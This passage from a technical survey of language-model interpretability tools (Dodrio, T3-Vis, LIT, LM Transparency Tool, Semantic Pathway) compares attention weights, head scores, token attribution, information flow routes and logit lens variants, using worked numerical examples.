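No single score did best in all of these tests, and a user who sees only a combined score can't tell which part went wrong. Some tools therefore show attention weights and token attribution in separate, linked views. They also have to help users pick a head. In *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey of interpretation methods and tools, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) warn that monitoring every head of a large language model can overwhelm people. Head scores narrow the choice, so they also determine which heads most users will look at.

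### Dodrio

Wang, Turko and Chau (2021) presented Dodrio, a browser-based tool that compares attention with token attribution and grammar. They demonstrated it mainly on a version of BERT with 144 heads. Dodrio draws the heads as a grid of circles and gives each head three scores.

The semantic score measures whether a head attends to words that carry meaning. Dodrio adds up the attention each token receives from the head and takes the cosine similarity between these totals and the tokens' sentiment scores. If a dataset has no sentiment scores, it uses saliency, another name for token attribution. Suppose the tokens of "a truly fresh film" receive 0.4, 0.6, 2.0 and 1.0 from one head and have saliencies of 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. The similarity is 0.96. But a head that spreads its attention evenly, so that every token receives 1.0, still scores 0.72, because neither list contains negative numbers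 that would lower the similarity. A fairly high semantic score is therefore weak evidence that a head responds to meaning.

The syntactic score compares a head's attention with a grammatical analysis that links each word to the word it depends on, such as an article to its noun. Dodrio treats the token each word attends to most as the head's prediction of that link. It computes the accuracy of these predictions for each type of link and uses the highest as the score. A head that links 85% of articles to their nouns but gets every other type of link wrong scores 0.85. English articles often come right before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the next word could score well without tracking grammar.

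By default, a head's importance score is its maximum attention weight, averaged over the texts in the dataset. This measures how sharply the head focuses, not how much the model's output depends on it. A head that gives the first token of every text a weight of 0.95 would rank as highly important, even though it may have almost no effect on the output. Users can switch to the sum of the absolute gradients of the head's attention weights, which reflects how strongly the output reacts to changes in those weights. This is closer to what most people mean by importance.

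The size of each circle shows the head's importance score. Its hue shows the semantic score minus the syntactic score, from blue at −1 through purple at 0 to red at 1. Its darkness shows the higher of those two scores, so a head that scores 0.8 on both is dark purple and one that scores 0.2 on both is pale purple.

When the user picks a circle, Dodrio draws that head's attention as a graph. Each node is a token, shaded darker for higher saliency, and the arrows represent attention weights. A threshold hides the weaker arrows. A dark node that receives no arrows is a token that matters to the prediction but gets little attention from this head. A separate view draws the grammatical links as arcs and highlights them when the user hovers over a word.

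Some of the agreement between attention and saliency in this graph is built in. If Dodrio computed the semantic score from saliency, a red head is by definition one whose attention goes to salient tokens, so a user who picks one learns nothing new from seeing its arrows point at dark nodes.

In one example, Wang and colleagues examined a review that praises a film, mocks its genre, and says that "it" offers a fresh view of an old type. In a semantically aligned head in layer 1, "it" attended strongly to "film". They took this as support for the idea that a pronoun refers to the noun with matching sentiment. The graph shows that the head links the right words, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether BERT used the link.

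They also loaded DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and found that its circles were all the same size because every head had an importance close to 1. They concluded that all of its heads are important. Under the default formula, however, a score close to 1 shows only that a head focuses sharply on something. When every head scores this high, circle size doesn't help a user choose between heads.

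### T3-Vis

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) described T3-Vis, a tool for researchers who fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further on one task. In their comparison with five other tools, including BertViz, only T3-Vis let users remove heads.

T3-Vis estimates a head's importance from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates how the loss $L$ would change if a parameter $w$ became zero:

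$$\Delta L \approx -w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

With $w = 2$ and a slope of −0.1, setting $w$ to zero would raise the loss by about 0.2. T3-Vis sums these estimates over all of a head's parameters, using validation data. The calculation doesn't need a separate run for each head, but it assumes that the slope stays the same as each parameter goes to zero. Removing a whole head is a large change, so the estimate can be far off.

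The tool arranges the heads in a grid by layer. Each cell shows the head's importance score as a number and a shade of colour, and a button replaces the scores with small attention maps. Another button switches between averages over the dataset and values for one text. To check an importance score, the user can click a head's close icon and see how the model's output for the selected text changes. This change may not match the score even when both are right, because the score covers the whole validation set rather than one text.

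T3-Vis shows the tokens of a selected text as coloured blocks. When the user clicks an input token, the blocks show where the chosen head attends from that token. When the user clicks an output, the blocks show attribution scores for it instead. T3-Vis users therefore have to remember one measure while looking at the other, whereas Dodrio puts both in one drawing.

T3-Vis offers two attribution methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and what Li and colleagues call input gradient. Their formula for input gradient multiplies the gradient by the input. In the subject–verb test by Arras and colleagues, this product did far worse on BERT-base than the plain gradient or relevance propagation.

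Li et al. describe how their colleagues used the tool to study BERTSum, a model that summarizes news articles by selecting their most informative sentences. These colleagues sorted the heads by importance, opened the highest-ranked ones and clicked on tokens in several articles. In some important heads, tokens attended mostly to other occurrences of the same word. For example, "victim" gave almost all its attention to other instances of "victim". In other important heads, tokens attended to tokens in the same sentence or to adjacent tokens. A second summarization model, RoBERTaSum, showed the same patterns.

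The head score helped the researchers decide where to start, but it did not show that these patterns make the heads important. A head might attend to repeated words but matter because of what it copies from them, or because of its behaviour on a few unusual articles. A stronger test is to build the pattern into a model and see whether it helps. In a 2022 paper, several members of the team injected patterns found this way into attention heads and reported better accuracy and efficiency on summarization and on dividing texts by topic.

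In another case, researchers used the attribution view to find out why a topic classifier had labelled a business question as sport. The text listed jobs in Michigan, and "hockey player", "football player" and "baseball player" had high scores. Li and colleagues write that the model "attended to" these words, but the scores came from the gradient method. When a tool offers both measures, this everyday use of "attend" makes them easy to confuse.

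### What later tools kept and changed

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) predates both tools and is still under development at Google. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a set of linked modules, including one for attention and one for token attribution. When the user selects a text in one module, the others update. The user can also edit the text and run the model again.

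Tenney and colleagues checked an attribution result by editing the input. A classifier had correctly labelled "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, and the attribution map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". When they removed "not", the prediction became strongly positive. When they restored "not" and replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it became mildly positive. The edits confirmed that the prediction depended on both words.

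Attention has since become less prominent in LIT. The project's code page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, lists attribution maps as a feature but doesn't mention attention. PAIR's *UI Guide* has no entry for an attention module either, though it says its module list may be incomplete.

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) added a module for long prompts that uses gradient scores and no attention weights. The user selects part of the model's output, and the module colours the preceding text by its score. It can add up token scores over words, sentences or paragraphs. In one example, a model prompted to recommend dishes suggested quiche to a user who can't eat eggs. The prompt contained several sample answers, and the sentence-level map highlighted one about onion soup that ended in the wrong recommendation. The developer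 corrected the sample and ran the prompt again.

Adding up the token scores within each passage makes long prompts readable, but it favours long passages. A sentence of ten tokens that score 0.1 each gets the same total as a single token that scores 1.0. Tenney and colleagues didn't find this to be a major problem in their case studies. They also caution that most attribution methods don't causally predict what a model will do, and present the scores as a guide to what to edit next.

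*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool whose attribution page shows heatmaps from gradients, integrated gradients or removal. A second language model turns the heatmap and a short list of its highest scores into a written explanation. The explanation is easier to read than the heatmap but can introduce new errors, so the tool also checks it for faithfulness.

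In *VISTA*, Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) remove one token at a time and merge three measures of the effect into one score. They present this as a contribution to attention visualization, although a removal score can't show where any head attends. *InTraVisTo* (2025) pairs decoded intermediate vectors with a diagram of information flow.

Linked views and the option to edit and rerun have thus lasted better than the grid of heads, which suited models with 144 heads and short texts. Some tools still show attention, however. Lee and colleagues list several that show it with token importance, including some that let users edit the attention weights. HeadVis also shows attention patterns and head scores.

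### How the choice of head score changes what users see

Two tools can direct the user to different heads in the same model, because each head score measures something different. The last two scores in this table come from research on retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a long text.

| Head score | Computed from | High for a head that |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum attention (Dodrio's default) | Attention weights | Focuses sharply, even on an empty first token |
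| Absolute gradients (Dodrio's option) | Gradients of the attention weights | Has attention weights to which the output is sensitive |
| Taylor importance (T3-Vis) | Gradients of the loss | Seems costly to remove |
| Token matching | Attention weights and the output text | Attends to the same word that the model then writes |
| Logit contribution | Attention weights, value vectors, output projection and unembedding | Raises the logit of the correct answer |

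Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tested how much the choice matters. The usual way to find retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, is to hide a fact in a long text and ask the model about it. A head gets credit when its highest attention weight falls on a token in the fact and the model generates that same token.

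Token matching works when the answer is a literal copy. But suppose the text mentions that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who has been to Paris. A useful head might attend to "Tower" and add the direction for "Yuki" to the residual stream, because earlier layers have already combined information about the two. Token matching would not count this head. When Gema and colleagues switched from literal questions to questions of this kind, the best head's score fell from 0.97 to 0.03, so a tool that coloured heads by this score would show an almost blank grid.

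Their alternative, LOCOS, scores each token $j$ by how much the head's output from that token raises the logit of the correct answer $y$:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\, u_y^{\top} W_O v_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector, $W_O$ the head's output projection and $u_y$ the unembedding vector of the answer. Kobayashi's score measures the whole length of the vector, whereas LOCOS measures only the part that points towards the answer. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, head A gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but contributes nothing to "Yuki", while head B gives it a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3. Sorting the heads by contribution instead of attention therefore moves B from behind A to first place.

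LOCOS then checks whether the contribution comes specifically from the hidden fact. Suppose a fact of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. The method scales the second figure down to 12 tokens, which gives 58.3 × 12 / 2,988 = 0.23, and subtracts it from 4.7 to get 4.47. The head's score is the average of these differences over the questions that the model answered well. A tool can compute $\phi$ for any text and any output token, but the full score requires a known answer and a known location for the fact, so it has to come from a benchmark rather than from whatever the user types.

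To compare rankings, Gema and colleagues disabled the top heads by replacing their queries with an average query, which made the heads attend almost evenly regardless of the text. They then gave the model 800 new questions from NoLiMa, a benchmark of questions that can't be answered by matching words. The table shows ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, for Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 with all heads working.

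| Heads ranked by | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Logit contribution (LOCOS) | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attention weight, with the same comparison inside and outside the fact | – | 0.148 |
| Token matching on literal questions | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, so the top five heads ranked by token matching were no more necessary for these questions than random ones. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads hardly affected simple arithmetic or the recall of facts from training, so these heads don't seem to be necessary in general.

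The method in the table's second row uses attention weights alone but, like LOCOS, compares the fact with the rest of the text. On the same benchmark, this comparison lowered the score from 0.337 with token matching to 0.148, and adding the value vectors and output projection lowered it to zero. More than half of LOCOS's advantage on this model therefore came from using attention weights better.

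Of the five other models, LOCOS clearly beat the attention-only version on two, roughly matched it on two, and did worse on Gemma-3-27B. Disabling 20 heads in that model left a score of 0.369 with the LOCOS ranking and 0.118 with the attention-only ranking. Gema and colleagues suspected that LOCOS was mismeasuring contributions that later layers transform, but correcting for this with the tuned lens closed the gap only when they disabled many heads. They conclude that the extra information makes the ranking more reliable across models, which fits the results better than a claim that it always makes the ranking stronger.

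The test would be circular if removing any heads that push towards an answer made that answer less likely. To check this, Gema and colleagues also disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which contribute to the answer mainly from outside the fact. Performance stayed near the baseline, so contributing to the answer's logit isn't enough to make a head necessary.

They also compared LOCOS with activation patching, which tests heads one at a time. They ran the model on a text without the fact, inserted one head's output from a run with the fact, and measured how far the answer's logit recovered relative to its strongest competitor. The two methods' top-ten lists shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. Some LOCOS heads may matter only as a group, because others can take over when one fails. Some in the first layer may be artefacts, since LOCOS ignores what later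 layers do to a head's output. A display of "the ten most important heads" would show mostly different heads depending on the method, so it should name the score it uses.

### When attention and attribution disagree

Token attribution and attention weights can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and predicts "Paris" with a probability of 0.8. A tool shows where one late head attends from "is", the position that produces the prediction, and how far the probability of "Paris" falls when each token is missing:

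| Token | Attention weight | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| capital | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| of | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| France | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The remaining 0.05 of the attention goes to "is" itself.

**High attention and high attribution.** The high scores for "France" are consistent with the head copying information about the country and so helping to produce "Paris", but they don't prove it. The removal score covers every route through the model, so the token's effect may have come through another head while this one added nothing. This head may even have lowered the logit, since some heads suppress the tokens they attend to. Computing $\phi$ would show whether this head pushes towards "Paris", and disabling the head would show whether the prediction depends on it.

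**High attention and low attribution.** "The" is probably an attention sink. In other cases, the head may copy a short vector from the token or, like head A, a long one that doesn't affect the answer. The low removal score doesn't show that the model can do without a sink, because removing "The" makes "capital" the first token, and "capital" may then become the sink. The score also doesn't show that the head is useless, because the head may matter for other texts.

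**Low attention and high attribution.** "Capital" affects the prediction, but this head barely attends to it. Another head may attend to it instead, or an earlier head may have moved the information to the position of "France", where this head reads it. A small attention weight may also produce a large contribution, as with head B. Or the attribution score may be too high, because removing "capital" leaves "The of France is", which is not a normal sentence. The table doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

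**Low attention and low attribution.** The two measures agree on "of", which probably contributes little. But removing one token at a time can miss repeated information. If the text had named France twice, each mention might have looked irrelevant until the user removed both. A low weight in one head also doesn't show how much the other heads attend to the token, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of heads.

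Comparing attention with saliency only makes sense if both concern the same step. In Dodrio, saliency refers to the final prediction, while an attention arrow can connect any two tokens. The arrow from "it" to "film" shows how one head updated "it", and the shade of "film" shows how much that word mattered to the prediction for the whole review, so the two could differ widely without conflicting.

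Attribution methods also often disagree with one another. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Michael Neely and colleagues found that attention did not correlate strongly with any of the attribution methods they tested, but on the transformer model, those methods did not correlate strongly with one another either. They questioned whether agreement with other methods is a fair test of attention. This weakens one of Jain and Wallace's two arguments, but not the one based on adversarial weights. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that practitioners often resolve such disagreements with ad hoc rules, such as relying on a favourite method. The edits to the gangster film review are a better example to follow, because they tested a specific prediction about what the classifier would do.

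## Tracing one prediction through the layers

An attention map covers one head in one layer, and a removal score covers every route through the model at once, so neither shows which route carried information from an input word to the output. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source tool from Meta that draws these routes as a graph and lets the user inspect any part of it. The tool builds the graph using the method from *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024), which scores each connection inside a model by how much it adds to the vector it feeds into.

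### The LM Transparency Tool, click by click

Suppose a user loads GPT-2 and enters "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The tool runs the model once and draws a column for each token, with the layers stacked from bottom to top. Circles mark the state of the residual stream after each attention block and each MLP. Green lines are attention connections between columns, and purple squares are MLPs.

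The user clicks the triangle above "to". The tool shows the connections that led to the prediction at that position, leaving out any whose importance falls below a threshold. The user can raise the threshold to make the graph sparser or lower it to make the graph denser. Ferrando and Voita drew the graph for this prediction at a threshold of 0.04. Clicking other triangles shows that some predictions have routes through many tokens and others through only a few.

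Next the user clicks a green line, such as one between "Mary" and "to". The tool identifies the head most responsible for that connection and shows the importance of the other heads at the same step. Users therefore find a head through its importance at one step of one prediction, whereas in Dodrio and T3-Vis they mostly choose a head by its score over a whole dataset. Selecting the head opens its attention map beside its contribution map, which shows how much the head adds from each token.

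Clicking a circle shows the tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that state (the logit lens readout). The tool also multiplies the last block's own output, rather than the whole stream, by the unembedding. It lists the highest-scoring tokens as promoted by the block and the lowest-scoring ones as suppressed. The user can repeat this for a single head or MLP neuron.

Tufanov and colleagues give an example in which the small model OPT-125m predicts the year a war ended, given that it began in 1732. The MLP in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32, which makes the model more likely to predict an end year after the start. In another example, neurons in the layer 5 MLP suppress the most recent input token. Attention maps can't show either effect, because MLPs have no attention weights. When the user clicks an MLP, the tool lists the neurons that contributed most at that step, which may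 not be the most active ones.

### Why weights and contributions have different totals

Each state after an attention block is a sum of vectors. One is the token's previous state, and the others come from the heads, one for each pair of head and attended token. Kobayashi's score takes the length of each of these vectors. Ferrando and Voita instead measure how close each vector $z_j$ lies to the sum $y$:

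$$\text{importance}(z_j,y)=\frac{\text{proximity}(z_j,y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k,y)}$$

$$\text{proximity}(z_j,y)=\max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\;0\right)$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

If a head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.5 each, and their value vectors after the output projection are (2, 0) and (6, 2), the head adds (1, 0) from the first token and (3, 1) from the second. Without the previous state, these contributions sum to (4, 1), whose entries add up to 5. The first contribution is 3 + 1 = 4 away from the sum, so its proximity is 5 − 4 = 1. The second is 1 away, so its proximity is 4. Dividing each proximity by their total, 5, gives the tokens importances of 0.2 and 0.8, although their attention weights are equal.

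The real calculation includes the previous state. If that is (4, 1), the new state is (8, 2) and the importances change:

| Source | Attention weight | Vector added | Importance without the previous state | Importance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second token | 0.5 | (3, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Previous state | – | (4, 1) | – | 0.5 |

The softmax makes the attention weights within a single head sum to 1 across the tokens, but a head's contributions sum to the head's importance, which is 0.5 in this example. The importance formula divides a total of 1 among everything that feeds into the new state, including all the heads and the previous state, so in a layer with dozens of heads, most have an importance far below 0.5.

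A head with an importance of 0.02 has a nearly blank row in its contribution map, while its attention row looks as full as any other head's. The fall from 0.5 to 0.4 for the second token doesn't mean that its attention weight was too high. To compare the maps, a user can divide each contribution by the head's importance, which gives 0.2 and 0.8 again.

Unlike Kobayashi's score, proximity takes direction into account. If two heads add (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to a previous state of (0, 3), both get an importance of zero.

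The formula also understates components that remove information. Suppose the previous state is (4, 0) and a head adds (−1, 0), leaving (3, 0). The distance from the head's vector to the sum is 4, which is greater than the sum's length of 3, so the head's importance is zero and the previous state accounts for all the importance. The head removed a quarter of the state but would not appear in the graph. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, and a head that cancels some of them usually adds to others, so the effect is rarely this extreme.

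The formula doesn't refer to any output token either, so the graph above "to" is the same whether the user wants to know why the model favoured "Mary" or why it gave some probability to "John". Attention rollout has the same limitation. The promoted and suppressed tokens partly make up for it, since they show which words a component pushed towards or away from.

### What the threshold keeps

To build the graph, the method starts at the final state of the chosen token and scores every connection into it. It keeps the connections that score above the threshold, then repeats the process from the states at their lower ends until it reaches the input. For each pair of tokens, it adds up the importances of all the heads that connect them.

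Each score therefore measures only a connection's share of the state it feeds into, so a connection that supplies half of a state passes the threshold easily, even if that state supplies only a twentieth of the next one. The threshold can also hide the combined influence of many tokens. If 20 tokens each supply 0.03 of a state, a threshold of 0.04 removes all of them, although together they supply 0.6 of it. The threshold also favors MLPs, because the method treats each MLP as a single piece but splits attention into many small ones. Ferrando and Voita suggest separate thresholds for MLPs and attention but did not try them.

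Despite these problems, the routes revealed patterns that would be hard to find in attention maps. Ferrando and Voita applied the method to 1,000 sentences in Llama 2 7B and found that the first full stop in a text behaves unusually. In most layers, every head and MLP contributes almost nothing to its residual stream. Later tokens attend to it as they do to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it acts as a second attention sink. This happened even with the full stop in "St. Thomas", which doesn't end a sentence.

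They also identified heads by contribution rather than attention, counting a head as a previous-token head if more than half of its influence came from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. Almost all of these heads were by far the most important in their layers. Other heads mattered only for certain kinds of text. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on ordinary web text, so a dataset-wide head score could lead a user to ignore them.

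### The speed advantage over patching

Researchers usually find such routes with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a contrasting text. For the sentence about Mary and John, the contrasting text might use three different names. Each replacement requires another run of the model, and a large model has an enormous number of connections to test.

Ferrando and Voita run the model once, then calculate the importances from the stored vectors. They report that this takes 5 seconds on the Mary-and-John task, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated patching method, on 50 examples. They describe their method as about 100 times faster. The ACDC time comes from the ACDC paper, so differences in hardware may account for some of the gap.

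The advantage is also much smaller against approximate patching. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) use gradients to estimate the effect of every replacement. Their method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, and on average it recovered known routes better than the existing automated methods they compared it with.

A route traced without interventions shows that a component supplied much of a vector, but not that the prediction depended on that component, because later layers may not use a head's output. Patching tests this dependence directly, though only relative to the contrasting text the researcher chose.

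Ferrando and Voita consider this choice a weakness of patching. Their example is a sentence that gives the year an event began and leaves the model to fill in the year it ended. Earlier researchers had used a start year ending in 01 as the contrast, assuming the model wouldn't need to compare numbers. Information flow routes showed the same heads active in both cases, presumably because the model still had to rule out 00. With a start year ending in 00, the number-comparing heads became less important.

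This is a good reason to choose contrasts carefully, but it doesn't show that closeness between vectors can replace an intervention. Patching is used to answer a specific question, such as why the model wrote "Mary" when one name appeared twice, so its results should change with the contrast. The routes include everything that contributed. On the Mary-and-John task, they included most of the heads that patching had found, along with several that are active in almost any sentence. These general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for a contrasting text.

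### How the routes performed in later tests

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether the highest-scoring connections are enough to reproduce a model's behaviour. They keep a fraction of the connections and set the rest to the values from a contrasting text. They repeat this at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure how far the result is from the full model's preference for the correct answer. A distance of 0 is best. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

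| Task | Random connections | Information flow routes | Attribution patching with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The routes did better than random connections in eight of the 11 combinations of model and task, and worse in three. Attribution patching did far better in all 11. Ferrando and Voita's original example, the Mary-and-John task on GPT-2 small, was one of the more favourable settings, with the routes scoring 0.42 and random connections 0.75.

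The benchmark puts the routes at somewhat of a disadvantage because it rewards finding what distinguishes one text from another, whereas the routes also include general-purpose heads. In a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use known connections, the routes ranked those connections as well as attribution patching did. Both scored 0.71, compared with 0.44 for random ranking. Still, users often want to know why a model wrote one word and not another, and a connection in the graph is only a possible explanation that they would need to test.

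Information flow routes have done better at ranking input tokens in long texts than in the short factual statements Jantsch and colleagues tested, where they scored below random. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B, mostly on tasks that require finding facts among distractors or following variable assignments. On a deletion test, the routes did better than removing tokens one at a time and better than AttnLRP on all 13 tasks. The type of task may explain the difference, since a long prompt with a few relevant sentences has more irrelevant text to rule out.

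DeltaTrace, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, beat the routes on 11 of the 13 tasks. It combines tracing with an actual intervention. It runs the model on the original text and again with the chosen tokens masked, then measures how much the log-probability of a fixed response changes. In one backward pass, it divides that change among the tokens. Where a head's attention weights $P$ and value vectors $V$ both change, it uses their averages over the two runs:

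$$\Delta Y=\bar{P}\,\Delta V+\Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

Suppose masking a token's context lowers an attention weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and a value from 3 to 1. The head's output falls from 1.8 to 0.2, a change of 1.6. The change in value accounts for 0.8 of this (the average weight, 0.4, times the change in value, 2). The change in weight accounts for the other 0.8 (the change in weight, 0.4, times the average value, 2). Information flow routes treat the weights as fixed and would attribute nothing to the shift in attention. DeltaTrace's scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured change. But DeltaTrace replaces the masked tokens with end-of-text markers, so its results may partly reflect how the model processes unusual input.

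When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a route can end at a word the model wrote earlier, without showing why the model wrote it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, a method that makes important reasoning tokens the targets of the next round of tracing. An LM Transparency Tool user would have to do this by hand, one triangle at a time. In Liang and colleagues' deletion test, FlashTrace beat information flow routes on 12 of the 13 tasks, mostly by small margins.

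The tool's age also limits it. The version that Tufanov and colleagues describe comes with GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, the newest of which dates from 2023. They tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters and designed it to run on a single machine. Users can add any model that the TransformerLens library supports by entering its name in a configuration file, but they have to write an interface for other models.

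Some recent model designs would require changes to the graph itself. Qwen3.5-9B, on which Liang and colleagues also tested DeltaTrace, combines ordinary attention with layers that store earlier tokens in a running memory. Those layers don't compute a softmax attention map, so the tool would need another way to define their connections.

### Semantic Pathway

*Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, 2025) presents a tool that follows one token's vector from layer to layer instead of drawing the connections between components. The tool combines attention arcs, the vector's path and the model's output probabilities. Singh and Mueller developed it on GPT-2.

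The user enters a prompt, lets the model continue it and clicks one of the generated tokens. A panel on the left lists earlier tokens, with larger type for those that received more attention in total across the layers. Clicking an earlier token draws its path as a chain of points, one per layer. GPT-2's states have 768 numbers each, so the tool reduces them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together.

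Clicking a layer adds red arcs from the preceding tokens, whose thickness shows attention averaged over the 12 heads. A pie chart at each point separates the token's attention to itself from its attention to others. At the end of the path, a radial plot shows the predicted word and its main alternatives, with longer lines for higher probabilities.

In Compare Mode, the user selects two generated tokens and sees the path of the same earlier token for each. Singh and Mueller compared the paths of "of" for the outputs "water" and "for". The paths diverged in the deeper layers, although the attention arcs were nearly identical. They concluded that attention alone doesn't determine a token's representation, and attributed the divergence to the model recomputing its states each time it generates a token.

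The conclusion is right, since value vectors and MLPs also change the states, but the example is doubtful evidence for it. GPT-2's mask prevents a token from attending to later ones. If the text up to "of" is the same in both cases, recomputing the state of "of" should give the same vector at every layer, apart from rounding. The difference more likely comes from the t-SNE projection, which positions each point relative to all the others and can produce a different layout when the set of points changes. Comparing the original 768-number vectors would show whether the state itself changed.

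Singh and Mueller warn that t-SNE can distort distances and that users should interpret the paths qualitatively. They also say that the attention-based influence scores may not reflect causes, and that averaging over heads can hide what individual heads do. The same caution applies to their observation that the first token often remains a strong influence and serves as a "contextual anchor", since it may just be an attention sink.

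The tool can also label each point on the path with the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings are most similar to it. In the middle layers, these labels were often function words such as "of" and "in". At the last layer they became erratic, with examples such as "SPONSORED" and "Reviewer", so the tool turns them off there. The logit lens, by contrast, is exact at the last layer, where it performs the model's own final step, and least reliable at the first.

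### How logit lens variants differ

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* in 2020, and later researchers have changed what happens to the intermediate vector before the unembedding. The variants can give different words for the same state because they answer different questions:

| Readout | Applied to | Fitted to | What the top tokens mean |
|---|---|---|---|
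| Logit lens | The residual stream | Nothing | The next token if the model stopped here |
| Component readout | The output of one block, head or neuron | Nothing | What this component promotes |
| Tuned lens | The stream after a trained correction for its layer | The model's final predictions | The best estimate from this layer of the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | The stream after multiplication by an averaged matrix | A sample of prompts | What the state tends to make the model write, now or later |

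Even a plain logit lens readout depends on whether the model's final normalization is applied first, which the LM Transparency Tool lets users choose. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. If the normalization triples both scores, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, and the prediction looks much more certain. Normalization can also change which token ranks first, because it scales some positions in the vector more than others. Katz and Belinkov (2023), whose earlier tool *VISIT* draws the model's computation as a flow of vocabulary readouts, describe these normalization steps as semantic filters that influence the output.

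The logit lens also assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. When this is false, the readout can be gibberish even though the state contains useful information. An answer may therefore be computed before the layer where it first appears in the readout. If "Paris" doesn't appear until layer 20, for example, an earlier layer may already have represented the city in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode.

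The tuned lens corrects for this with a small trained transformation for each layer, while leaving the model unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that it was more predictive and less biased than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. But a transformation trained to match the final prediction can learn that certain early states usually lead to "Paris", so "Paris" may appear in the readout before the model has computed it. In the paper's causal experiments, the lens relied on features similar to those the model uses, which reduces this concern but doesn't rule it out for a particular prompt.

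The Jacobian lens averages the effect of a state on the model's final vectors at the same position and all later ones:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and the average covers many positions and prompts. Because the average includes later positions, the top word may not be a candidate for the next token. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. A user who expected a next-token prediction would mistake these words for an error.

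The Jacobian lens is meant to work in earlier layers than the logit lens, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes its readouts as noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. Evidence on whether it improves on the logit lens differs between models. The GPT-2 replication found it worse, while *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that its reviewers replicated the core claims on the larger Qwen 3.6 27B. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, so users can compare the two methods on many of them.

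A fitted lens can also reflect the text used to fit it. According to *Sparse Readout Prism*, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese gave readouts in different languages for the same state. A user who saw Chinese words might conclude that the model was "thinking in Chinese" when the language came from the lens.

A bias toward common words is another source of error in early layers. Both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens include a constant that raises the scores of some tokens regardless of the text. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a correlation of 0.656 between this constant and how often tokens occur. Removing the constant worsened the target token's rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910 with the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the Jacobian lens. The right word can therefore rank high in an early readout largely because it is common.

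Users can check for this by changing the prompt. If "Paris" ranks high at layer 3 for "The capital of France is", they can replace "France" with "Italy" and look at the same layer again. If "Paris" ranks about as high as before, its rank depended little on the word "France".

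## Explaining why a head attends where it does

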